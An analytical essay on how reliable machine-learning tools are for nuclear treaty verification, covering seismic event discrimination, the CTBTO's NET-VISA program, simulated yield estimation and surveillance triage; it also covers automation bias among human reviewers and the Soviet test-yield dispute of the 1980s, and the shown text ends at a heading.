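Seismologists have the most experience with this problem, and their standard test is based on physics. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, producing strong compressional waves (P waves), which move the ground back and forth along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves (S waves), which move the ground sideways. A high ratio of P-wave size to S-wave size therefore suggests an explosion. *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*, by Walter, Dodge and colleagues, found that ratios measured above about 2 hertz separated North Korea's six declared tests very effectively from natural earthquakes in the region.

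Two tremors of magnitude 3.6 to 3.8 in southern North Korea, 330 to 400 kilometres from the nuclear test site, gave seismologists a reason to use the method on new events in June 2019 and May 2020. In *Discrimination of seismic events (2006-2020) in North Korea*, Tibi, of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, compared two kinds of P wave with Lg, a train of shear waves that travels through the Earth's crust. Tibi combined the two ratios in a quadratic discriminant function, which draws a curved boundary between groups of known events and classifies a new event by the side it falls on. The function correctly classified all six nuclear tests and the earthquakes that followed the 2017 test. Tibi concluded that both southern tremors were natural. The ratios distinguished the collapse of a cavity after the 2017 test from the explosions, but not clearly from the earthquakes.

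This is good evidence about North Korea, where all six tests took place at one site. A claim that the country had secretly tested again in May 2010 led to a similar study, *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*. It began with known earthquakes and explosions recorded at a single station in north-east China. Such local comparisons are possible only where a state has already tested. For a first test at a new site, seismologists would have to use data from explosions elsewhere.

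The archives of past tests also hold fewer independent cases than their size suggests. *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors* describes a network trained on 149,326 recordings of earthquakes and 3,523 of nuclear explosions. But many stations can record the same explosion, and states have tested repeatedly at the same places. Barama (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, therefore separated the training and test data by explosion, so that a model could not score well by recognising an explosion from its training data. Newswise's *Nuclear tests detectable with 99% accuracy* reports a method that improved accuracy from 82 to 99 per cent on known tests in the United States. That result does not establish how accurate the method would be in another country's rock.

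Kong and colleagues tested how well models distinguish explosions from earthquakes in regions they were not trained on. They compared a deep-learning network, the P/S ratio alone and a combination of the two, using data from 90 chemical explosions and many more earthquakes in four parts of the western United States. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random explosion above a random earthquake, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they mixed the regions and split the data at random, the network reached 0.99 and the ratio alone 0.872. When they trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, the network did much worse, the ratio did only a little worse, and the combination did best in all four regions. The random split may also have inflated the network's score, since recordings of one explosion could be in both the training and the test data.

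Other studies had similar results. One network classified 2023 events in the Chinese province of Fujian with 94.9 per cent accuracy from single stations, but its accuracy was only 85.9 per cent in Shandong and 87.9 per cent in Utah. *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) covers events around the mine at Kiruna in northern Sweden. Networks there distinguished between any two of three event types (earthquakes, blasts and other mining events) with at least 90 per cent accuracy, which the P/S ratio did not achieve. A network trained in the United States fell below 90 per cent. The reason is unclear, but it could be the geology or the type of blast. The American explosions were single shots near the surface, while the Swedish miners fired theirs in rapid sequence at a depth of 800 to 900 metres.

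A government that wanted to use such a network against a state with no testing history would have to apply it to both unfamiliar rock and a nuclear explosion, whereas most recent training examples are chemical explosions. Faint events, such as the signals from China in June 2020, are harder still to assess because few stations record them well.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Nuclear Explosion Monitoring with Machine Learning* concludes that the laboratory's own global model is not accurate enough to process millions of recordings a day, a task in which false positives are "mere annoyances" but missed tests are unacceptable. Those priorities suit a first filter, because an analyst then reviews the results. A government deciding whether to make a public accusation would have to worry much more about false positives.

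### Building events at the test-ban data centre

The CTBTO's data centre in Vienna has unusually good error figures for NET-VISA, the program that groups station signals into candidate events. The figures cover an earlier step than telling explosions from earthquakes, because NET-VISA does not identify what caused an event. It proposes a set of events and calculates how well they would explain what each station detected or failed to detect. It then moves signals between events, adjusts times and places, and drops any event whose signals are better explained as noise or echoes. After the program entered operation in 2017, it re-estimated many of its statistics every week from the previous 60 days of events that analysts had saved. The developers chose 60 days after weighting each false event one tenth as heavily as a missed one.

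Analysts check the automatic events and publish the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which lists those that enough stations recorded. The table compares NET-VISA with the older program for July 2018 to July 2019.

| | Older program | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bulletin's events that the program found | 70% | 86% |
| Share of the program's events that are not in the bulletin | 56% | 53% |

More than half of the automatic events therefore did not reach the bulletin, even with the better program. Some of these were real but too small to qualify, so the share of false events was lower than the table suggests. The programs also missed 30 and 14 per cent of the bulletin's events, which analysts or other tools had to add.

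All these figures depend on treating the analysts' bulletin as the truth. In the presentation *Trustworthy AI Systems*, Tomuta, who heads the data centre's software section, asks, "What is our ground truth?" In one trial, analysts went back over three days of data they had already finished and reviewed 116 extra events proposed by NET-VISA. They accepted 42 as real, six of them large enough for the bulletin. An evaluation against their original list would have counted all 42 as the program's mistakes. In a second trial, covering five days, developers removed the events that analysts had found with another search tool. Analysts accepted 75 of the 177 candidates that NET-VISA then proposed. After all analysts gained access to its extra events in 2018, they saved 4.6 per cent more events than in the preceding period of equal length.

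These measured error rates are for finding seismic events, nearly all of which are natural. Tomuta lists as a risk that natural events dominate the training data, and names model design and targeted tests as safeguards against missing man-made ones. NET-VISA uses a map of past earthquakes, which could in principle lower the score of an explosion in a quiet area. To guard against this, its designers gave every place on Earth some chance of an event. When they ran it on data from 2013, North Korea's test that year got an event score of 821.5, and its location contributed a penalty of only 12.7. A much weaker explosion would have a lower score, so the same penalty could matter more.

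In 2025 a working group of member states agreed to make NET-VISA's list the starting point for analysts' review at the data centre, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The older program had detected all six North Korean tests, a record NET-VISA will have to match.

### Learning from simulated tests

If no real examples are available, developers can simulate them. Very small nuclear tests are one such case, and the global network is likely to miss them. Nuclear-armed states largely interpret the test-ban treaty as forbidding any experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction. That interpretation still allows subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out. Both kinds of experiment can take place inside a steel vessel underground, and an inspector who arrived months later could measure the gamma rays coming through the vessel's wall.

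In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues trained models to estimate a nuclear test's yield, the energy it releases, from gamma rays. They simulated 6.6 million combinations of yield, plutonium mass, vessel thickness, time since the test and other conditions, then made ten versions of each with random noise, giving 66 million gamma spectra. From each spectrum they calculated up to 82 ratios between the gamma rays of fission products and those of plutonium-239, since a larger yield leaves more fission products for each gram of plutonium. The best model used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

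On simulated spectra not used to train it, the model correctly placed more than 95 per cent of tests above or below a limit of 1 kilogram of TNT equivalent, even when their yields were within 100 grams of the limit. Its estimates of yield from these spectra had an average error of 12.4 per cent.

The error rates depend heavily on how close a test's yield is to the limit. With a limit of 10 kilograms, the model wrongly marked 13 per cent of tests with a true yield of 9 kilograms as violations, and it missed 2 per cent of those with a yield of 13 kilograms. It made almost no mistakes far from the limit. Its overall false-positive rate would therefore depend on how often compliant states work just below the limit. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues restricted most of their tests to yields within a factor of ten of the limit, because easy cases would have inflated the scores.

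Inspectors would also need to know roughly what kind of experiment had taken place. When the researchers trained the model on a narrow range of vessel thicknesses, plutonium masses or waiting times and tested it on a wide range, it did worse than with any other combination of ranges, so they recommend training on broad ranges. Giving the model the time of the test improved its results at low yields, and giving it the plutonium mass helped at high yields. Vessel thickness made no clear difference. But a wrong value for one of these inputs makes the model less accurate than no value at all, and the inspected state would often supply this information.

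No data from real very low-yield tests have confirmed any of these figures, and the researchers do not expect such data to be readily available. Their simulations all use one composition of plutonium and one type of steel, and leave out complications such as debris from an earlier experiment in the same vessel. The 66 million simulated spectra make the estimates precise under these assumptions, but running more simulations would not show whether the assumptions are correct.

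Even an exact yield might not show whether a state had broken the rule as nuclear-armed states interpret it. The rule depends on whether the chain reaction sustained itself, which the gamma rays do not directly reveal. A yield above a few tens of grams of TNT equivalent means that it must have, but a lower yield is not enough to tell. The researchers suggest that a treaty limit based on yield would be easier to verify.

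### Sorting surveillance footage in Europe

Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, has plenty of real footage. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in May 2026, describes a new tool for reviewing it. The tool can reduce the number of events that inspectors review by hand from 700 in six months to 11, a cut of 98 per cent. The Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters.

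*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that avoids some of the trouble with unfamiliar sites by training a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. The paper explains that suitable labeled images are scarce and that objects and activities vary greatly between facilities. The software adds a small classifier to a general vision model to sort images into two groups. To reduce the labeling work, it selects the images whose labels would be most useful, has an inspector label them and extends those labels to similar images. The developers also ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates. Each camera still has its own error rates, which can change if the operator installs a new crane or alters the lighting.

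The 98 per cent figure measures work saved, and it would be just as high if the software had kept 11 events at random. For safeguards, the important figure is the number of relevant events among the 689 that the software set aside. If inspectors checked all 689 and found nothing relevant, the 3 ÷ n rule would support a miss rate below about 0.4 per cent of discarded events. That still allows for up to three misses in another six months like the first, a range that a longer trial would narrow.

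All 11 events could be lawful even if the software selected them correctly. Inspectors train it to find activities they want to see, such as the movement of a fuel cask, and most of these are legitimate. An accuser could use the footage as evidence that a cask moved, but the software's selection of that footage would add nothing to the case against the state.

### Where measured error rates exist

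The record is best for tasks that come up every day and worst for the violations themselves.

| Task | Measured on | Not yet measured |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping signals into seismic events | Tens of thousands of events a year, as judged by analysts | The share of secret nuclear tests missed |
| Telling explosions from earthquakes | Past tests at known sites, chemical explosions and mine blasts | Error rates for a first nuclear test in a new region |
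| Estimating the yield of a very small test | Simulated spectra | Any error rate on real debris |
| Selecting surveillance footage | Activities that inspectors consider relevant | The share of real diversions found |

These gaps affect alerts and all-clears differently. If the false-positive rate is firmly known to be 1 per cent, a sensitivity between 61 and 100 per cent gives an alert a likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by false-positive rate) between 61 and 100, so the uncertainty hardly changes the strength of the evidence. If the false-positive rate could be anything from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the ratio varies tenfold for a given sensitivity. An accuser can therefore tolerate a poorly known sensitivity, but needs a false-positive rate measured on compliant sites that closely resemble the accused one. For an all-clear, the unknown sensitivity matters much more. An all-clear from a model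 that misses 2 per cent of violations is about 20 times stronger as evidence of compliance than one from a model that misses 39 per cent.

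## Do human analysts catch the machine's mistakes?

The error rates given so far are for models working alone. In treaty monitoring, an analyst reviews the alerts, and treaty bodies respond to doubts about AI by citing this review. The IAEA, for example, says that people draw its conclusions. How well the review protects an innocent state depends on how often analysts reject false alerts.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for instance by confirming a false alert from a faulty camera. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine did not mark it. Errors of commission can lead to a false charge, and errors of omission let violations go undetected. Omissions are especially hard to catch when software removes material from view. For example,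 an inspector who looks only at the events that Euratom's tool selects cannot notice an event it wrongly left out.

### Searching images with a fallible model

Sandia National Laboratories ran a series of experiments with nuclear safeguards in mind. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) showed online workers 120 cloudy grey images with ten small shapes in each. The workers had to say whether any shape was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar, and 60 per cent of the images contained one. A simulated model drew a blue box around any shape it classified as a T. The researchers controlled the model's accuracy and told the workers that it might be wrong.

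Without any boxes, 37 workers judged 80 per cent of the images correctly and found about 74 per cent of the Ts. Another 208 workers had the model's help at one of six levels of accuracy, three of which are shown here.

| Model's accuracy | Workers' overall accuracy | Wrong boxes they rejected | Unmarked Ts they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

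The workers caught most wrong boxes, because checking one took only a glance. They did much worse when the model missed a T, and found fewer of those Ts than people who had no model. These were the platform's top-rated workers. In a later experiment with 587 less strictly selected workers, one group used a model that made only false alarms and another used a model that made only misses. When the model was 90 per cent accurate, the first group rejected 64 per cent of the wrong boxes and the second found 37 per cent of the unmarked Ts.

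Omissions could be more common in real safeguards work. Most of these images contained a target, whereas diversions of nuclear material are very rare, and people are known to be bad at spotting rare targets.

*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, used a task closer to an inspector's. Participants looked for the curved cooling towers of power stations in photographs that also showed windmills, smokestacks and steam. The model that helped them was right 80 per cent of the time. Online novices made more mistakes when the model was wrong than when they had no model. A small group of nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia benefited from correct outputs and did no worse with incorrect ones.

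That is encouraging, but specialists recognise cooling towers easily. Gastelum and colleagues expect safeguards experts to behave more like novices when assessing unfamiliar equipment, which is arguably where a hidden programme would be hardest to recognise.

People are more likely to overlook a model's misses than its false alarms, so Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to set thresholds low and accept more false alarms. They expect other analysts, including senior ones, to weed these out. The advice makes sense for a first filter, but a low threshold lets through weaker alerts, and an accuser has to allow for that.

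### Military judgments under time pressure

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

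People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. However, very few participants were specialists, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, they estimated that wrong AI advice led 8 per cent of cadets to switch to the wrong answer, against 18 per cent of the comparison group. Military training may explain the difference, but the surveys were three years apart and the cadets were better at the task to begin with, although the estimates adjust for skill in the practice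 rounds. The experiment could not measure omissions, because everyone who could revise an answer had just received a recommendation.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made hardly any difference. It is sensible to respond to test results if the tests are relevant.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

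The most informative recent experiments tested doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

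Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three altered ones, it averaged about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the advice was optional and that about 70 per cent of participants did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not establish whether flawed advice was worse than none.

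A wrong answer can be much more persuasive when evidence seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer questions unaided. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

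In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so the questions with apparent support may also have been harder. Still, treaty analysts face a similar risk if a language model cites a real shipping record in support of a false conclusion.

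Image readers can be even more suggestible. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

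Other figures are low mainly because the model was rarely wrong. In a trial of AI-assisted pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that wrong predictions led doctors into error in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. But the model was wrong in just 120 observations, so doctors were misled in one in ten of the cases where they could have been. The one-in-ten rate is more relevant to a state facing a false alert.

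### From doctors to treaty analysts

Few such experiments have tested intelligence analysts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that 32 analysts became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones after training. That skill matters for open-source monitoring, but the analysts did not have to reject wrong advice from a machine. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that "experienced professionals" were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation an AI gave. Self-described experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms.

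The percentages from medicine do not apply directly to treaty analysts. The doctors and radiologists worked alone on short cases, and the experimenters had made the machine's errors common. A treaty analyst may have weeks, can consult colleagues and can often obtain other kinds of evidence, which should help. But an analyst may never learn whether a dismissed alert was real, and so has few chances to learn which of the machine's outputs to distrust.

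The contrast between Sandia's experts and the experienced radiologists probably reflects how easy the outputs were to check. It is easy to see whether an image contains a cooling tower, but the right category for a mammogram can be doubtful. If so, analysts should be good at rejecting an alert when the supposed fuel cask is visibly a cleaning trolley. They would be less reliable when software has labelled a faint seismic signal an explosion, and disputes between states are more likely to concern signals of that kind.

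### What an analyst's agreement is worth

An analyst who saw the machine's score before confirming an alert has not reached the same conclusion independently. This matters a great deal for the photo model, because the probability of a violation after one of its alerts was about 9 per cent.

Suppose an analyst who doesn't know about the alert studies the photographs and correctly identifies 90 per cent of violations. The analyst also mistakes 10 per cent of compliant sites for violations, and this rate is the same among compliant sites that the model wrongly flagged. A "yes" from the analyst then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and raises the probability of a violation to about 46 per cent.

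Now suppose the analyst sees the score, goes along with it half the time, and otherwise judges as before. The analyst then confirms 95 per cent of the real violations but also 55 per cent of the false alarms. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" drops to about 1.7, and the probability of a violation rises only from 9 to 14 per cent. Several analysts who have all seen the score can be swayed in the same way, so a unanimous panel may add little further evidence.

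In this example, however, seeing the score does not make a rejection weaker evidence. The analyst who saw the score rejects 5 per cent of real violations and 45 per cent of false alarms, and the one who did not rejects 10 and 90 per cent. The ratio is one to nine in both cases, so either rejection lowers the probability of a violation to about 1 per cent. An accuser who says that experts confirmed an alert should therefore also say whether they knew the score and how many other experts disagreed.

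### When nearly every alert is false

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss alerts out of habit. If 1 alert in 1,000 is real and an analyst reviews 250 a year, a real one will turn up about once every four years. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so supervisors could not tell that analyst from a careful colleague by their results.

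Laboratory research supports the concern. Matzen and colleagues review earlier work in which people complied less with systems prone to false alarms than with systems prone to misses. In one of these experiments, Dixon and colleagues had people do a tracking task while an automated system monitored something else for them. Frequent false alarms slowed them down, because they had to check each one, and they made more errors even when an alert was correct. Studies of whether treaty analysts dismiss alerts are hard to find.

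Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems, because the figure apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper's totals roughly match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. A clearer example in the paper is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

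When analysts dismiss correct alerts, the whole process catches fewer violations. If the photo model marks 95 per cent of violations but analysts pursue only 60 per cent of the correct alerts, the process catches 57 per cent. A finding of no violation is then much weaker evidence of compliance than the model's test results suggest. A state planning to cheat could exploit this by first setting off many alarms with harmless activity, such as repeated crane movements at night.

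Lowering the threshold, as Gastelum and colleagues advise, makes this problem worse. But they do not recommend lowering it so far that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the model.

### Which remedies work

*Judging before seeing the score* does not stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. The participants in the aircraft surveys and in Chanda and colleagues' experiment all answered first, and some still switched. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared using AI before and after answering in a trial with 70 American physicians. Those who used a customised GPT-4 from the start scored 85 per cent, and those who consulted it after answering scored 82 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The AI was usually right, so the trial did little to test whether physicians would resist bad advice.

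The better reason for analysts to judge before seeing the machine's finding is that this leaves a record of what they thought without it. That record is useful only if the monitors keep it and report it alongside the final judgment.

Seeing the analyst's answer may also sway the machine. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Even so, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it had those answers, compared with only 3 per cent when it did not. An agency that asks a language model for a second opinion should therefore leave the analyst's view out of the prompt.

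*Blind second review.* Another analyst studies the raw data without seeing the score or the first analyst's verdict. The arithmetic above is a strong argument for this, although controlled tests of how well it works when the machine is wrong are hard to find. The reviewer could still guess that every file had triggered an alert. Mixing in files that the model did not flag would prevent that and also give reviewers a chance to find what the model had missed.

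The best direct evidence on whether displaying a model's uncertainty helps people catch its mistakes comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

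The design of the display also affects how well people use a classifier's output. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) reports that people searched simple artificial displays better when the strength of the highlighting followed the classifier's output. All-or-nothing highlighting did not help them. Treaty monitors would have difficulty finding an uncertainty figure worth showing. The traffic light in the physicians' trial came from the average rating of three other language models, and nobody can check how well such ratings would work for secret violations. Adding a visual explanation is not a reliable substitute. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues found it did not remove the harm from biased advice.

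*Training.* Physicians in Pakistan were still misled by the machine's mistakes after twenty hours of general instruction, though the trial had no untrained group and so cannot show whether the instruction helped somewhat. More specific instructions had mixed results at Sandia. Workers told only to do their best found 20 to 30 per cent of the Ts that the model had missed, depending on the model's accuracy. Those warned to look out for model errors of any kind found 35 to 41 per cent, while those warned specifically about missed targets found about 30 per cent. Workers did best, finding 36 to 51 per cent, when told that the images without a target mattered most, which led them to search the unmarked images more carefully. Safeguards managers could similarly set aside time for reviewing unmarked footage.

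*Seeded test cases.* Supervisors can slip staged violations into the queue and count how many the analysts pursue. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Staged violations would show whether analysts habitually dismiss alerts, and false alerts with known innocent causes would test for automation bias. The sample-size rule from the previous section applies to analysts as well as models, so a handful of staged cases would support only a weak claim.

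Indirect evidence suggests that visible mistakes keep people alert. With a model that was 90 per cent accurate, the Sandia workers rejected 89 per cent of wrong boxes when two thirds of the model's errors were false alarms, but only 50 per cent when one third were. Harvard D3 describes a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to accept its choice automatically. These findings favour inserting known errors into a good model's output, rather than using a bad model. The monitors would have to remove every inserted error before passing the file on, because a fake violation that reached a government could start a dispute.

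In assigned dissent, one member of the team argues the accused state's side. This method also lacks a direct test with machine alerts. It is probably more useful when the dissenter has the raw data and can request new images, because the dissenter might then find an innocent explanation rather than only question the reasoning in the alert file.

### When people and machines do better together

An analyst can be worth keeping in the process without catching every mistake. Four of the experiments allow a comparison of people alone, machines alone and the two together.

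| Experiment | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for Ts (Matzen and colleagues) | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 71% | 88% | 83% |
| Medical cases (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | about 90% | 82–85% |
| Predictions with displayed uncertainty (*Designing for Appropriate Reliance*) | 53% | 80% | 67% |

People did better with the machine than without it in every case, but the combination beat the machine alone only in the search for Ts. (The machine's figure for the dermatology questions is derived from Chanda and colleagues' counts.) The T searchers who had help were a more select group than those without it, but less select workers in later experiments still scored 91 to 95 per cent with the same model, which scored 90 per cent alone. The combination's advantage over the machine therefore does not depend on using the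 best workers.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) shows why a combination can fall short. Participants followed the AI without being able to tell its good advice from its bad, so their accuracy rose on every case it got right and fell on every case it got wrong. The T searchers could inspect a box themselves, so they kept most of the model's correct answers and corrected many of its mistakes.

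Combining a person and a machine also helps more when the machine is not far better than the person. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people working with an AI that was right only 58 per cent of the time did better than either alone. Knowing how a model tends to behave can also help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that giving people such descriptions improved accuracy in two of three tasks, and in one of them the combination beat both the person and the AI. A treaty analyst could benefit similarly from knowing that the photo model tends to mistake a certain kind of cooling plant for a violation.

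Whether these conditions hold has to be tested for each type of alert. Hood recommends that managers measure the joint performance of people and AI as well as the AI's own error rates. For a public charge, the joint false-positive rate matters more, because the accuser is relying on alerts that an analyst has already approved. Measuring it would require giving analysts many false alerts from compliant sites, under normal working conditions, and counting how many they confirm.

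## What happened when earlier charges rested on contested technical evidence?

Long before machine learning existed, analysts endorsed wrong inferences and governments used them to accuse other states. In each of the six disputes below, someone used measurements, samples or images to claim that a state was breaking its obligations. The charges about a Soviet radar and about North Korea's plutonium held up. The other four did not, for reasons that could also undermine a charge based on machine-learning output.

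### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. The treaty was not ratified until 1990, but both governments said they observed the limit from 1976. American estimates soon put several Soviet tests well above it. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the Carter administration protested privately, and that during the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union in public of "likely" violations.

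American seismologists could not visit the Soviet test site, so they estimated yields from P waves recorded at distant stations. They first calculated a magnitude, written mb, which rises with the logarithm of the wave's amplitude. They then converted it into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote one formula for Nevada and another for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan:

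Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. A test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula gets log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or 2.67, which is a yield of about 470 kilotons. A legal test would therefore appear to have about three times the permitted yield. Another Nevada formula, which the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) quotes, gives about 370 kilotons for the same magnitude.

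The difference arises because the mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits it well. A 1965 US test gave American scientists direct evidence of the problem. The test, called Longshot, exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

The remedy was to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitudes, and the argument came down to its size. With Khalturin and colleagues' formulas, a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would yield these estimates:

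| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 260 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 170 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

In 1977 the US government adopted a correction of 0.2. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, argue that the evidence already supported a correction of at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk. According to van der Vink and Paine, the official reviewers chose a low value to avoid underestimating Soviet explosions. That is reasonable for screening that must not miss violations, but the government then used the results to accuse the Soviet Union.

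Supporters of the charge saw the correction itself as a political manoeuvre. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes it as an alternative to challenging Moscow directly, and says that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to exceed the limit by roughly a factor of two. The tests would have looked much the same if the correction had been too small.

They also had an argument that did not depend on any formula. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk became markedly bigger about two years after the limit took effect, so if the Soviets had been testing right up to the limit until then, they must have exceeded it afterwards. But *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, points out that nobody knew whether the earlier tests had reached the limit. The Soviets might have moved their larger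 tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site.

The Soviet government rejected the accusation. Outsiders could test it using Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot mantle. Evernden and Marsh compared P-wave and Rayleigh-wave yield estimates for 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times the Rayleigh-wave yields. The two agreed after a correction of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. A separate method, based on P-wave travel times, also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

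These checks left some doubt about individual tests. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of about 155 to 195 kilotons for several large explosions after 1978, though they thought small errors in the formulas could explain the excess. Sykes and colleagues calculated that the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

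Measurement error alone was likely to put some readings above the limit. The US government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about a quarter would exceed 190. By one method of estimation, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests were above the limit, as were about the same number of American tests. Combining three independent seismic methods would have reduced the factor of two to about 1.5, but averaging could not remove an error that all the P-wave readings shared.

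Officials sometimes treated this uncertainty as evidence of guilt. In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency explained the finding of "likely" violations by saying the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This reasoning is backwards, because a high reading is weaker evidence when the method is less accurate.

Van der Vink and Paine are not neutral about this history. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their paper is not independent of it. But the surface waves and the formulas do not depend on their view of the Reagan administration's motives.

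### What the Joint Verification Experiment settled

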